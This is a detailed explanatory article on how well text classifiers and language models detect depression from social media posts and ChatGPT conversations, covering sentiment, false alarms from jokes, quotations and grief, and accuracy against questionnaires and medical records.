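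A separate threshold for each forum would help little, because the average sentiment scores of depressed and non-depressed users differ by only 0.05 within each forum. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, a random depressed user would score lower than a random non-depressed user in the same forum about 56% of the time.

Real data show a less extreme version of this pattern. In *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, Sharma and Sirts used a program to sort Reddit posts into 4,187 topics and compared sentiment within them:

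| Topic | Group | Negative posts | Positive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Depressed | 46.4% | 14.4% |
| Relationships | Controls | 31.3% | 13.4% |
| Animals | Depressed | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Animals | Controls | 23.9% | 19.1% |

How negative a post is depends partly on its topic. Depressed users were negative about animals less often than controls were about relationships. Depressed users were still clearly more negative than controls about relationships, so the difference can show even on an unhappy topic. But a program that flagged every negative post about relationships would flag nearly a third of the controls' posts on that topic and miss more than half of those by depressed users. Depressed users were also noticeably more positive than controls about art, television series and gaming skills.

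### More negative posts, and more positive ones

Sharma and Sirts used part of SMHD, the Reddit dataset from which researchers had removed mental health posts. They took 1,316 users with a stated diagnosis of depression and 1,316 randomly chosen controls, and kept posts of 3 to 200 words. That left about 195,000 posts by depressed users and 364,000 by controls. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets labelled each post.

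| Label | Depressed users' posts | Controls' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Neutral | 47.9% | 58.2% |
| Positive | 24.5% | 20.4% |

The researchers had expected depressed users to write more negative posts, but not more positive ones. They concluded that depressed users express more emotion, both positive and negative. Post length may explain part of this. Depressed users' posts averaged 35 words, compared with 25 for controls, and a longer post has more room for an emotional remark.

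Given these percentages, a single post's sentiment is almost useless for detecting depression. Depressed users wrote 35% of all posts, 41% of negative posts and 39% of positive ones. A positive post was therefore almost as likely as a negative one to come from a depressed user, and both were more likely to do so than the average post. A program that compared random pairs of posts, one by a depressed user and one by a non-depressed user, and picked the more negative post as the depressed user's would be right about 51% of the time, counting ties as half.

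Errors by the sentiment programs could hide a somewhat larger difference. Sharma and Sirts tested two programs on 200 Reddit posts that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. VADER agreed with the hand labels on 69% of the posts and RoBERTa on 66%. VADER had reached an F1 of 0.96 in Hutto and Gilbert's original test on tweets, but it did not do as well on these posts.

The researchers chose RoBERTa because VADER more often confused positive posts with negative ones. They reported 21 such errors for VADER and 7 for RoBERTa. However, the paper's results table lists the same counts under different labels, which would mean VADER made fewer of these errors than RoBERTa, 16 against 22. Either way, RoBERTa mislabelled about a third of the sample.

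A dictionary would also have missed most of the emotional posts. About 72% of all posts contained none of LIWC's positive or negative emotion words. Among these posts, RoBERTa labelled 23.7% of those by depressed users as negative and 16.3% as positive, compared with 19.1% and 13.3% for controls. Depressed users' extra positive posts came mainly from these posts without emotion words. The researchers had expected them to come from posts that mixed positive and negative words.

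Sadness and anger words also appeared in posts that were positive overall. One person wrote that their favourite symphony saddened them, another admired a piece of art that also frustrated them, and a third said that walking the dog always helped when they were feeling low. LIWC can even count a name as an angry word, as it does with "Madder" in "Rita Madder is freaking great".

To see whether this was a wider pattern, the researchers calculated how much more positive depressed users were than controls in each topic:

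*y* = (positive − negative) for depressed users − (positive − negative) for controls

For animals, *y* is (28.0 − 26.0) − (19.1 − 23.9) = 6.8, and for relationships it is −14.1. A linear regression then used 63 LIWC measures to predict *y* across 4,174 topics. On topics where depressed users used more sadness or anger words than controls, the model predicted relatively more positive sentiment.

That doesn't mean sad words make a post positive. The regression also included the total rate of negative emotion words, which covers sadness and anger. It therefore compares topics with the same total, and the result may only mean that sadness and anger words are less tied to a negative tone than other negative words, such as those for worry. The model explained 26.6% of the variation in *y*. The individual posts are better evidence that a count of sad words can misrepresent what someone wrote.

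### Sadness and depression leave different traces

A depressed person's writing may differ from a sad person's more in style than in tone. *Language Patterns Discriminate Mild Depression From Normal Sadness and Euthymic State* (Smirnova, Cumming and colleagues, 2018) compared 124 Russian-speaking patients with 77 healthy volunteers. Psychiatrists judged 35 volunteers to be normally sad, with low mood and current problems such as money or work. The other 42 were in a normal, stable mood (the "euthymic state" of the title).

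Everyone wrote about the same two subjects: their current life and expectations, and the meaning of life. A difference in assigned topic therefore can't explain the results. The researchers coded grammar and style by hand.

| Feature | Mild depression | Normal sadness | Stable mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns, such as "I", per ten sentences | 3.45 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Negative pronouns, such as "nobody", per ten sentences | 3.75 | 1.54 | 1.29 |
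| Repeated words or phrases per ten sentences | 3.77 | 1.66 | 1.26 |
| People who wrote mainly in the present tense | 0% | 89% | 48% |

Sad volunteers used personal pronouns no more often than volunteers in a stable mood. The sad volunteers mostly wrote in the present tense, while every patient wrote mainly in the past tense. A statistical model based on such features classified 89.6% of people correctly in cross-validation, compared with 62% for labeling everyone depressed.

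This separation would probably be weaker elsewhere. The sad volunteers had hardly any symptoms, averaging 3.8 points on the Hamilton depression rating scale, compared with 2.4 for the volunteers in a stable mood and 14.3 for the patients. A person in deep grief would be much harder to distinguish from the patients. Only 27 of the patients were diagnosed with a mild depressive episode, and most of the others had adjustment disorders, which are reactions to stressful events.

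Some of the published figures also look wrong. The study reports exactly 4.00 inversions of normal word order per ten sentences for all 124 patients, and identical averages for omitted words and similes. Other researchers would need to repeat the study before anyone built a classifier on these features.

In *Depression, Language, and Affect*, Bernard, Baddeley and colleagues (2016) separated mood from depression more directly by inducing temporary moods in participants and accounting for how depressed they already were. Depression affected the use of first-person pronouns, such as "I", while a temporary negative mood affected third-person pronouns, such as "they". According to Sharma and Sirts's summary, frequent negative emotion words were linked more to negative mood than to the level of depression.

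A program that counts negative words may mainly measure how people feel when they write. Depressed people are probably in a bad mood more often, which would give sentiment some value, but healthy people have bad days too. Counting "I" instead would not fully solve the problem, because research links that word to negative emotion in general.

### How much sentiment helps over a longer period

Averaging many posts makes a single bad day matter less. Suppose every post by a depressed user had a 27.6% chance of being negative and every post by a control had a 21.5% chance, with no other differences between people. If we picked one user at random from each group and compared 148 posts from each (the average for the depressed group in the Reddit study), the depressed user would have the higher share of negative posts about 89% of the time.

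People differ in temperament and in what they write about, and averaging over each person's posts doesn't remove those differences. When Sharma and Sirts combined all of each user's posts, negative emotion words made up about 0.7% of depressed users' words and 0.5% of controls' words. The gap was 0.65 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen depressed user would have a higher share of negative emotion words than a randomly chosen control about 68% of the time. For "I" and similar words, the figure would be 71%.

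Even 68% may be too high, because Cohan and colleagues found no significant difference in negative emotion words in the full dataset. Sharma and Sirts suggest that limiting post length and testing fewer language measures made the differences easier to detect.

A 2019 meta-analysis that they cite found weaker correlations with depression, 0.12 for negative emotion words and −0.21 for positive ones. These account for about 1% and 4% of the variation. With equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, correlations of this size would correctly identify the depressed person in a random pair, one from each group, about 57% and 62% of the time. A lack of positive words was therefore a better sign of depression than an excess of negative ones, though still a weak one.

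Studies fairly consistently link depression with more negative language. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, found that people with depression express negative emotions more often, although their greater use of first-person language was the most consistent finding. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared depressed and healthy people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia, and found a more negative tone in the depressed participants' speech. Groups can differ in this way even when there is a large overlap between individuals.

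Changes in a person's sentiment over time may be a more useful sign of depression than their average sentiment. Sharma and Sirts cite two studies that linked greater variation in the use of negative emotion words to depression. Two people could use negative words at the same average rate over a year, but the one who alternated between very gloomy and neutral periods would be more likely to be depressed.

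The evidence is mixed on whether changes in a person's use of positive and negative words track changes in their symptoms. PsyPost's *language use predicts depression and anxiety severity over time* describes a study of spoken language in which they did not. A stable pattern of negative language seemed to be the better indicator.

In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) took a screenshot every five seconds for a year from the phones of 145 adults, 111 million in all, and asked about symptoms every two weeks. Day-to-day changes in how positive or negative a person's screen content was, and in how emotionally intense it was, predicted later changes in depression and anxiety, but differences between people did not.

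The two studies measured different things, and neither focused on what people post. Much of the text on a phone screen is written by other people, and an upsetting news story can make that text more negative even when the owner writes nothing. If the result holds for people's own posts, a program would do better to compare each person's current sentiment with their usual level than to apply one threshold to everybody. That would require weeks of posts from each person, so it would not help with people who rarely post.

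## Which posts cause false alarms?

Many false alarms come from posts that use the language of depression or distress but don't describe the writer as having an illness. In a 2026 study of the social network Bluesky, a language model flagged 152 of 250 posts as mental health disclosures, and human annotators rejected 110 of them. The rejected posts included awareness campaigns, remarks about public figures and figures of speech. Sincere posts about grief or a bad day also cause false alarms, as do some posts about religious beliefs or toothaches.

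### What misleads a classifier

The posts in this table are invented.

| Type of post | Example | Misleading cue | Context that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion or advocacy | "One in twenty adults has depression. Where are the clinics?" | "Depression" | The post contains nothing about the writer |
| About someone else | "My brother hasn't left his room since March. I'm scared for him." | Withdrawal, fear | The brother has the symptom |
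| Quotation or fiction | "'I died long before the war ended.' Chapter 12 wrecked me." | "I died", "wrecked me" | The quotation marks and the chapter number |
| Joke or exaggeration | "Printer jammed again. I have lost the will to live." | "Lost the will to live" | The trivial cause |
| Nostalgia or bleak writing | "The pier is gone, and so is everyone who danced on it." | Loss, absence | The writer often posts poems and is otherwise active and cheerful |
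| Grief or frustration | "Dad's funeral was on Tuesday. I can't stop crying." | Crying | Whether the crying eases over the following weeks |

A careful reader can tell from each post alone that the brother is the one who has withdrawn and that the writer with the printer isn't really in despair. The funeral post is harder because it is sincere and describes the writer's own state. Only later posts could show whether the grief has turned into an illness, so a classifier that processes one post at a time may flag the funeral post however well it handles language.

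### General talk about mental health

In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) counted this kind of error. In May and June 2025, they collected 9,988 public posts that matched a list of words about depression, anxiety, panic, insomnia and seeking help. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, then labelled each post 1 if the writer disclosed their own mental health symptoms or distress, and 0 otherwise. The model received only the post, without the replies, the profile or anything else by the same writer. The researchers repeated the process for suicidal thoughts with another word list and 8,346 posts.

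Two annotators independently labelled a sample from each collection and settled their disagreements by discussion. They accepted a post only if it contained an explicit disclosure about the writer. They rejected news, advocacy, jokes, hypothetical statements, stories about other people and anything ambiguous.

| | Mental health disclosure | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 250 | 276 |
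| Accepted by the annotators | 43 | 65 |
| Flagged by Llama-3-8B | 152 | 38 |
| False alarms | 110 | 2 |
| Misses | 1 | 29 |
| Precision | 0.276 | 0.947 |
| Recall | 0.977 | 0.554 |
| Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) | 0.595 | 0.762 |

Llama-3-8B agreed with the annotators on 56% of the mental health posts, while a program that always answered 0 would have agreed on 83%. Many of the false alarms contained mental health vocabulary, including metaphorical uses of "depressing" and "panic". This fits the keyword bias that Shao and colleagues found in other small models.

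For suicidal thoughts, the model missed more posts than it wrongly flagged, probably because that category is much narrower. A post had to express a wish, intention or plan to die, and the model seems to have flagged little except plain statements of these. The posts it missed were often short or indirect, or made sense only as part of a conversation. The mental health category, by contrast, covered everything from hopelessness to insomnia, and the model flagged almost anything on the subject. Making the model more cautious about flagging posts in both categories would therefore reduce false alarms about mental health but cause it to miss more suicidal posts.

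The recall of 0.554 may be too low. Llama-3-8B flagged 26% of the whole suicide collection but only 14% of the sample. If the researchers drew posts at random within each label, weighting the sample to match the collection raises recall to about 0.73. The same correction hardly affects the mental health results, where precision stays at 0.276 and recall falls to 0.96.

The human labels are uncertain too. The two annotators' agreement was only moderate (0.595), and both came from computing and applied AI and had no formal clinical training. Because they applied a strict rule, they may have counted some vague but genuine disclosures as false alarms. They also counted a flag as correct if the writer disclosed any mental distress of their own, so some of the 42 correct flags could be false alarms for a depression classifier, for example if the writer had panic attacks but no depression.

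The model flagged 53% of the posts that the annotators rejected. That rate applies only to posts that contain a word from the list. It would be far lower in a random sample of Bluesky posts, because most of them are about something else.

A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce their errors, so a perfect copy of Llama-3-8B would raise the same 110 false alarms. Chhetri and colleagues trained five compact models on the mental health labels. The best reached an F1 of 0.905 against labels from the same source, but those labels had an F1 of only 0.431 against the annotators' labels.

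### Other people's troubles and other people's words

Comments under sad songs are a good test of whether a classifier can distinguish being moved by a song from being depressed. For *BanglishDepYT*, Roy, Sharif and Islam (2026) collected 191,000 Bengali comments from YouTube and labelled 1,000 of them by hand. They counted a comment as depressive if it expressed the writer's own emotional state, and as non-depressive if it reacted to something external. By this rule, saying that a song always makes you cry is non-depressive, while saying that you cry alone every night is depressive. They labelled 417 comments depressive, based on what each comment expressed rather than on a diagnosis of the writer.

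The researchers read 50 misclassified comments and report that false alarms may come from empathy with another person, emotional reactions to sad songs or videos, and exaggerated frustration. They don't say how many errors were of each type. An invented example of empathy is "I cried reading this, sister. I know this pain." The words "cried" and "pain" suggest depression, but the classifier lacks the story the writer is replying to. Missed comments tended to contain understated distress or a mix of English and Bengali written in Latin letters, which the models didn't always handle.

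Text cleaning also affects these errors. Standard cleaning for Bengali deletes emoji and everything in Latin letters, and it reduced one comment about despair and loneliness to an empty string. Roy and colleagues kept the Latin-letter words and replaced common emoji with tags. This raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.86 for a support vector machine and from 0.84 to 0.86 for BanglaBERT, a Bengali version of BERT, but it didn't help the other two models. The benefit may be smaller on ordinary comments, because the researchers chose most of their 1,000 comments for features such as emoji and Latin-letter words. Their emoji list also treats a crying emoji as a strong sign of depression, although people post the same emoji under songs they love.

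A post about the writer's own feelings after someone's suicide isn't necessarily a sign of depression. The labelling scheme in *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) therefore has a separate class for bereaved people who are coping. One example is a person whose girlfriend had killed herself 12 years earlier, and who had since turned to meditation and helping others. A program with only the labels "depressed" and "not depressed" could easily label such a post "depressed" because of words such as "killed herself" and "grief".

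Quotations cause a similar error. The classifier in *PAT* first scores each post from 0 (no sign of depression) to 3 (serious), then passes a user's 16 highest-scoring posts to a second model, which labels the person. It flagged one control user who had long stretches of "moderate" posts and occasional "serious" ones. Many of these posts, especially the "serious" ones, were bleak quotations from comics or films.

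Selecting the darkest posts makes false alarms especially likely for fans of dark stories. Suppose someone writes 2,000 posts and quotes a grim line of dialogue in 16 of them. If those 16 get the highest scores, the second model receives only those, which are 0.8% of the person's posts. An older method, which selects posts by their similarity to descriptions of symptoms, has the same weakness. The researchers give the example of a post that uses the word "cry" about a beautiful film. Their own scoring method did somewhat better, with F1 scores of 0.640, 0.665 and 0.866 on three datasets, compared with 0.625, 0.649 and 0.812 for selection by similarity.

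The classifier also lists the symptoms behind each label, but a reviewer could not rely on that list to catch a false alarm. For one healthy user, the classifier gave high weight to suicide, which the user had never mentioned. When the researchers checked a sample of depressed Reddit users, the top-ranked symptom appeared in the posts only 61% of the time.

### Jokes and exaggeration

Newer language models should recognise most jokes about printers, but they can still raise many false alarms. In the same study, two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus, did so on the eRisk 2018 data, even though their prompt explained the difference between clinical expressions and passing exaggeration and included solved examples of depressed and non-depressed users. The test portion of the data had 43 depressed users and 299 controls. The last two columns are estimates from the published averages.

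| System | Precision | Recall | Controls flagged | Share of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.294 | 0.943 | 97 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.553 | 0.810 | 28 | 9% |
| *PAT* | 0.640 | 0.675 | 16 | 5% |

An instruction to ignore exaggeration didn't prevent false alarms in general, and the systems with fewer false alarms also missed more of the depressed users. These results don't show how many of the flagged controls were joking, and the most capable models of late 2026 may do better.

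### Stories, homework and old memories

No published study seems to have tested a depression classifier on poems, memoirs or fond recollections by people who aren't depressed.

The closest real-world evidence comes from Gaggle, a program that monitors what pupils write on school accounts. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, uses it to look for signs of depression, self-harm, threats and other dangers, according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch. An Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025) found that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Another Associated Press report, *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025), describes a pupil whom staff called to the principal's office because of a short story. The alerts cover much more than depression,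 so they don't give a false-alarm rate for it, but they show that software can mistake an assignment for a personal statement.

Nostalgic posts may also cause false alarms, though the evidence is indirect. In Smirnova and colleagues' study, the patients wrote mainly in the past tense, unlike most of the sad volunteers. A classifier that learned this difference could flag someone happily remembering a childhood holiday. A first-person poem about loss would contain several cues, including "I", the past tense and words for sadness.

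Depressed people sometimes use a lyric to say what they can't say directly, so a classifier that ignored all poems and quotations could miss real signs of depression. The writer's other posts might help show whether a quoted line is a real sign or a false alarm. For example, they might show that the writer quotes every film they see, or that they have stopped seeing friends.

### Grief, self-criticism and bad days

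Everyday frustration was the largest source of false alarms in Utsa's study of anxiety on Reddit, where 534 false alarms involved self-critical language. In one post, the writer was annoyed at having forgotten a meeting again. Self-critical posts tend to be negative and use "I" often, and the classifier measured both. The word "again" could hint at a lasting problem with concentration, which is a symptom of depression, but it could just as well mean that the writer had forgotten two meetings that month.

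Large language models make similar errors with longer texts. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), a model predicted symptoms from interviews about people's lives. It wrongly flagged remarks such as "I need more" and a participant's admission that they were difficult to get along with. These remarks may describe real difficulties, but they don't meet the threshold for a symptom of depression.

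Bereavement is the hardest case because grief can disturb sleep, appetite and mood, as depression does. In an example from *PsyEval* (2023), two older models gave different answers about a user who had lost a girlfriend and friends to drugs. GPT-3.5 labelled the user depressed because of the loss, while GPT-4 responded that guilt and distress about a death didn't necessarily indicate depression. GPT-4's answer seems right, but some bereaved people become depressed, and a rule that treated every sad post after a death as grief alone would miss them.

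### Religion, toothache and video games

A classifier that uses a person's whole posting history can also mislabel them because of their interests. In *Enabling Early Health Care Intervention by Detecting Depression*, Owen, Antypas and colleagues (2023) examined individual users whom their classifiers had confidently mislabelled. They started from RSDD, the large Reddit dataset without posts from mental health forums, and found 70 depressed users whose diagnosis they could date approximately. They matched each one with ten controls who had written a similar number of posts, and used only posts from before the estimated diagnosis date.

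The researchers tested nine classifiers with one, three, five and ten controls per depressed user. The classifiers included MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, which are language models adapted to text about mental health, and a support vector machine that used word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.

| Controls per depressed user | Best classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everyone |
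|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MentalBERT | 0.660 | 0.848 | 0.738 | 0.667 |
| 3 | MentalBERT | 0.657 | 0.509 | 0.562 | 0.400 |
| 5 | MentalRoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.286 |
| 10 | Support vector machine | 0.212 | 0.371 | 0.268 | 0.167 |

With equal numbers of depressed users and controls, MentalBERT flagged roughly 31 of the 70 controls. With more controls in the training data, the language models flagged a smaller share of them but missed far more depressed users. With ten controls per depressed user, the best language model had an F1 of 0.057 and found only about two of the 70 depressed users. Labelling everyone "not depressed" is right 91% of the time in such data, and the language models had probably learned to do little more than that. The support vector machine found about 26 depressed users but raised about 97 false alarms.

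The study's headline F1 of 0.64 is therefore much too high for the test with 70 depressed users and 700 controls. It matches the average F1 from two easier tests with 56 depressed users, one with one control per depressed user and the other with three.

For each test, the researchers picked the depressed user and the control whom the best classifier mislabelled most confidently. Some users were picked more than once, so the total was eight people.

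| User | True label | Classifier's confidence in the wrong label | Words written | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c13 | Control | 91–95% | 8,489 | god, jesus, people, life |
| c521 | Control | 99% | 1,513 | team, suck, elo, game |
| c535 | Control | 91% | 1,595 | people, shit, reddit, guy |
| c481 | Control | 96% | 258 | pain, tooth, clove, cat, vet |
| d13 | Depressed | 93–99% | 1,696 | love, diablo, zoidberg, dead |
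| d38 | Depressed | 94% | 1,888 | welcome, invite, warlock, titan |
| d52 | Depressed | 87–94% | 1,225 | team, player, goal, hamster |
| d57 | Depressed | 98% | 55,897 | good, time, people, problem |

Owen and colleagues suspect that the word "pain" caused the false alarm for c481. Cloves are a traditional remedy for toothache, so this person was probably writing about a sore tooth and a sick cat. The researchers attribute c13's false alarm to religious vocabulary. They couldn't find a convincing reason for c521's. One guess is that "suck" comes from complaints about losing, since "Elo" is a rating for players of competitive games.

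The researchers attribute several of the misses to positive words such as "love", "welcome" and "invite". The subject of the posts seems a likelier explanation. Diablo is a video game and Zoidberg a cartoon character, and d38's words look like invitations to play online, which needn't express warmth. In RSDD as a whole, "game", "team" and "player" were among the words most typical of controls, while "people", "life" and "relationship" were typical of depressed users. A classifier that learned this contrast would tend to flag a healthy person who writes about God and how to live, and to miss a depressed person who writes about football and a hamster. The contrast would not explain c521, a gamer whom MentalBERT classified as depressed with near certainty.

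Nobody tested these explanations, for example by deleting "pain" and running the classifier again. Eight extreme cases also can't show how common each type of error is. Too little text may have contributed to the errors, since six of the eight users had written fewer than 1,900 words, compared with averages of about 24,900 for depressed users and 11,700 for controls.

Sentiment labels would probably not have corrected these errors. Owen and colleagues used a language model to label posts from the 24 weeks before diagnosis as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts made up a larger share of depressed users' posts than of controls' throughout, peaking four to eight weeks before diagnosis. However, the change over time was not significant in a regression, so the peak may be due to chance. Depressed users' odds of writing a positive post rather than a neutral one were also 1.21 times those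 of controls. For negative posts the ratio was 1.16, and the two ratios did not differ significantly. Sharma and Sirts found the same pattern in their Reddit data.

The researchers also conclude that the last 12 to 16 weeks of posts are the most informative, but the evidence is weak. With one control per depressed user, BERT did best on the last 12 weeks, with an F1 of 0.726, and scored 0.710 on the full history. But MentalBERT did best on the full history in the same test, and so did BERT with three controls per depressed user.

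### When the control user may be depressed

Some apparent false alarms may be correct. The control user in *PAT* who quoted comics and films had also written about domestic violence and a long period of low mood. The researchers suggest that flagging this person could be a useful warning of risk. No clinician had assessed the user, so the "not depressed" label was only an assumption.

Like Aguirre and colleagues, other research teams acknowledge this problem. *Temporal Mental Health Dynamics on Social Media* (2020) reports that its control group probably includes diagnosed users, whom the researchers did not try to remove. Yates and colleagues and Mankarious and colleagues excluded everyone who had posted about mental health, but this still leaves in depressed people who don't post about it. It also removes healthy campaigners and worried relatives, so a test on these controls can't measure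 how often a classifier would flag them.

Some recorded false alarms may be correct, because some controls may have hidden depression. As a rough calculation, suppose that 40 of 1,000 controls are depressed, in line with the 4% in Harrigian and Dredze's Twitter data, and that a classifier flags 60% of depressed people and 10% of healthy ones. It would flag 24 depressed controls and 96 healthy ones, and a researcher would record all 120 as false alarms, although a fifth of them were correct. If the classifier flagged only 20% of the depressed controls, because they reveal less, 8 of 104 recorded false alarms would be correct.

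Undiagnosed illness therefore probably doesn't explain most false alarms, unless far more than 4% of controls have it. The classifiers that Ernala and colleagues trained on proxy labels also flagged most of the healthy volunteers, whom clinicians had screened for psychiatric disorders.

A questionnaire can't fully settle whether a flagged control is depressed, because people can understate their symptoms. *DepressLLM* (2025), which compared personal narratives with PHQ-9 scores, includes a participant whose direct mention of sadness and depression suggested they may have misreported their symptoms on the questionnaire. Clinical interviews with the flagged controls would be better evidence than their posts or their scores.

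The Bluesky annotators rejected posts raising awareness of depression because those posts disclosed nothing about the writer. Some campaigners have depression themselves, but flagging their awareness posts as disclosures is still an error.

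## How accurate are classifiers on people assessed by questionnaire or medical record?

Classifiers do better than guessing, but not by much. A classifier for Facebook posts reached an AUC of 0.69 against medical records (guessing gives 0.5). Against questionnaires, classifiers scored between 0.56 and 0.59 on tweets and 0.59 on private ChatGPT conversations. Estimates for whole populations have stronger support, because averaging over many people cancels some of the errors.

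### Labels that don't come from the posts

Questionnaires and medical records give the fairest test of a classifier because their labels don't depend on what people chose to post. Someone who never mentions depression online can still score 15 on the PHQ-9, and labeling them healthy counts as a miss. Flagging a healthy campaigner who posts about depression every day but scores 2 counts as a false alarm. Proxy labels, which are based on the posts themselves, would hide both errors.

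Independent labels can also be wrong. People can understate their symptoms on a questionnaire, and some people with major depression score below the usual cutoff. Medical records miss anyone who never saw a doctor about their depression, or whose doctor didn't recognise it. Depressed people who avoid help out of shame therefore end up among the healthy controls, as they do with proxy labels. Records can also wrongly count someone as depressed now, because a diagnosis code may reflect only what the patient said about the past, as Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) point out in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*.

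### Facebook posts and hospital records

The researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a large American city hospital, and 2,903 agreed to share their records and social media data. Of the 1,175 who could log in to Facebook, 176 had a depression code in their records. The main test used the 114 who had written at least 500 words before that code first appeared. For each of them, the researchers randomly picked five patients without a depression diagnosis and used only what those patients had written before the same date. After one exclusion, 683 people remained.

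This design prevents the classifier from learning how people write once a doctor has told them they are depressed. It also leaves out patients whose records showed depression before they had posted anything on Facebook, which was true of 49 of the 176.

The classifier was a logistic regression on words, two-word phrases and 200 automatically generated topics. Its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for demographics alone and 0.59 for the length and frequency of posts. Among the 307 patients who had posted in every period studied, the last six months of posts before diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, and posts from three to nine months before diagnosis gave 0.62. Other papers tend to quote the 0.72, but a standard approximation puts its 95% interval at about 0.64 to 0.80, so it may not be a real improvement on 0.69.

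Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that their model performs about as well as screening questionnaires. They base the comparison on a separate study of 1,551 elderly Americans, which checked two questionnaires against insurance claims. The questionnaires did poorly, but this may be because insurance claims also miss undiagnosed depression. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Facebook posts could replace a questionnaire. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.69 that flags 15% of healthy people detects about 37% of depressed people. The PHQ-9 questionnaire detects 85% at the same false-alarm rate when the benchmark is a clinical interview.

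Part of that gap arises because medical records miss undiagnosed depression. If 10% of the controls had undiagnosed depression and wrote just like the diagnosed patients, the classifier could only guess which of the two groups a person belonged to. The measured AUC would then be 0.9 × *A* + 0.1 × 0.5, where *A* is the AUC against people who really are healthy. For a measured AUC of 0.69, *A* is 0.71, so the missed diagnoses would lower the AUC by only 0.02.

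The study probably also made the test easier by excluding 40 potential controls with related diagnoses, such as recurrent depression or bipolar disorder, and another 36 who took antidepressants without a depression code. Excluding them was a sensible precaution against mislabelled controls, but it removed people who would have been hard to classify.

The topic most strongly linked to a later diagnosis contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Depressed people visit emergency departments more often, but anyone who sees doctors often also has more chances to be diagnosed, so the classifier may have partly detected hospital contact. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, which covers 999 patients, Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 disease categories, and diabetes was among the easiest to predict.

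### Tweets and nine questionnaires

The results on Twitter were much weaker. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* covered 1,006 people, most of them paid online workers, who filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health and gave the researchers access to their accounts. The researchers ran LIWC on up to a year of each person's Twitter activity, trained a linear model on 70% of the participants and tested it on the other 30%.

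The model explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores. Age and gender alone explained 3.9%, and adding the LIWC measures raised this to 4.5%. Having more text helped a little, but the model still explained only 4.3% among the quarter of participants with the most data.

The model was not specific to depression either. Applied to the other questionnaire scores, it explained 4.1% of the variation in generalised anxiety and 3.5% in schizotypy, a set of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. Both figures are higher than the one for depression. It predicted social anxiety as well as it did depression, but was worse on eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and apathy, and no better than chance on alcohol abuse and impulsivity. Some overlap is inevitable because people often have both depression and anxiety. Still, a flag from such a model would mean something like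 "possibly distressed", and a clinician would have to find out why.

The study's most informative comparison kept the people and the type of classifier the same and changed only the label. One version counted people as depressed if they scored above the questionnaire's cutoff, and the other if they had used a word beginning with "depress" at least once, as 44% of participants had. The researchers left out all tweets from days when such a word appeared, so the classifier could not rely on the word itself.

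| What counted as "depressed" | AUC | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score above the cutoff | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Used a word beginning with "depress" | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The classifier was good at identifying people who talk about depression but poor at identifying those who have it. Mentioning depression was a very weak sign of having it: half of the people who had mentioned it scored above the cutoff, compared with around 40% of those who never had. The 40% is an estimate based on the published error rates, which imply that about 45% of all participants scored above the cutoff.

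The 0.83 may partly reflect how much people tweeted. Someone who writes 100,000 words is more likely to use "depressing" than someone who writes 500, and word count was one of the LIWC measures. If so, the keyword label is even less useful as a substitute for an assessment.

LIWC may have been too crude to pick up any signs of depression, and Twitter may be a poor place to look for them. Facebook studies have generally found stronger links. *Head versus heart*, for example, found a correlation of 0.31 between measured depression and a BERT-based model's predictions from Facebook posts. But age and gender alone gave a correlation of 0.25, and combining them with the posts gave only 0.32. Adding the posts thus increased the variation explained from about 6% to 10%.

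Severe illness may be easier to detect. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* describes people who had been hospitalized with mood disorders or schizophrenia. Their Facebook activity distinguished them from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first admission. Most of the cases that screening has to find are milder.

### Private conversations with ChatGPT

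People who hide depression in public might reveal more in private writing. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who also completed the PHQ-8. Of those people, 195 scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

The two groups did use ChatGPT differently:

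| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| "I" and similar words per 1,000 | 25.3 | 30.8 |

These are averages, and individuals overlapped heavily. The best classifier, a logistic regression on LIWC measures of what people typed, had an AUC of 0.591. Its precision was 0.341 and its recall 0.487, so it found about 95 of the 195 people with high scores and wrongly flagged about 184 of the other 571. Flagging everybody would have given a precision of 0.255 and a slightly higher F1, 0.41 instead of 0.40. Sehgal and colleagues consider the classifier too weak for screening or triage.

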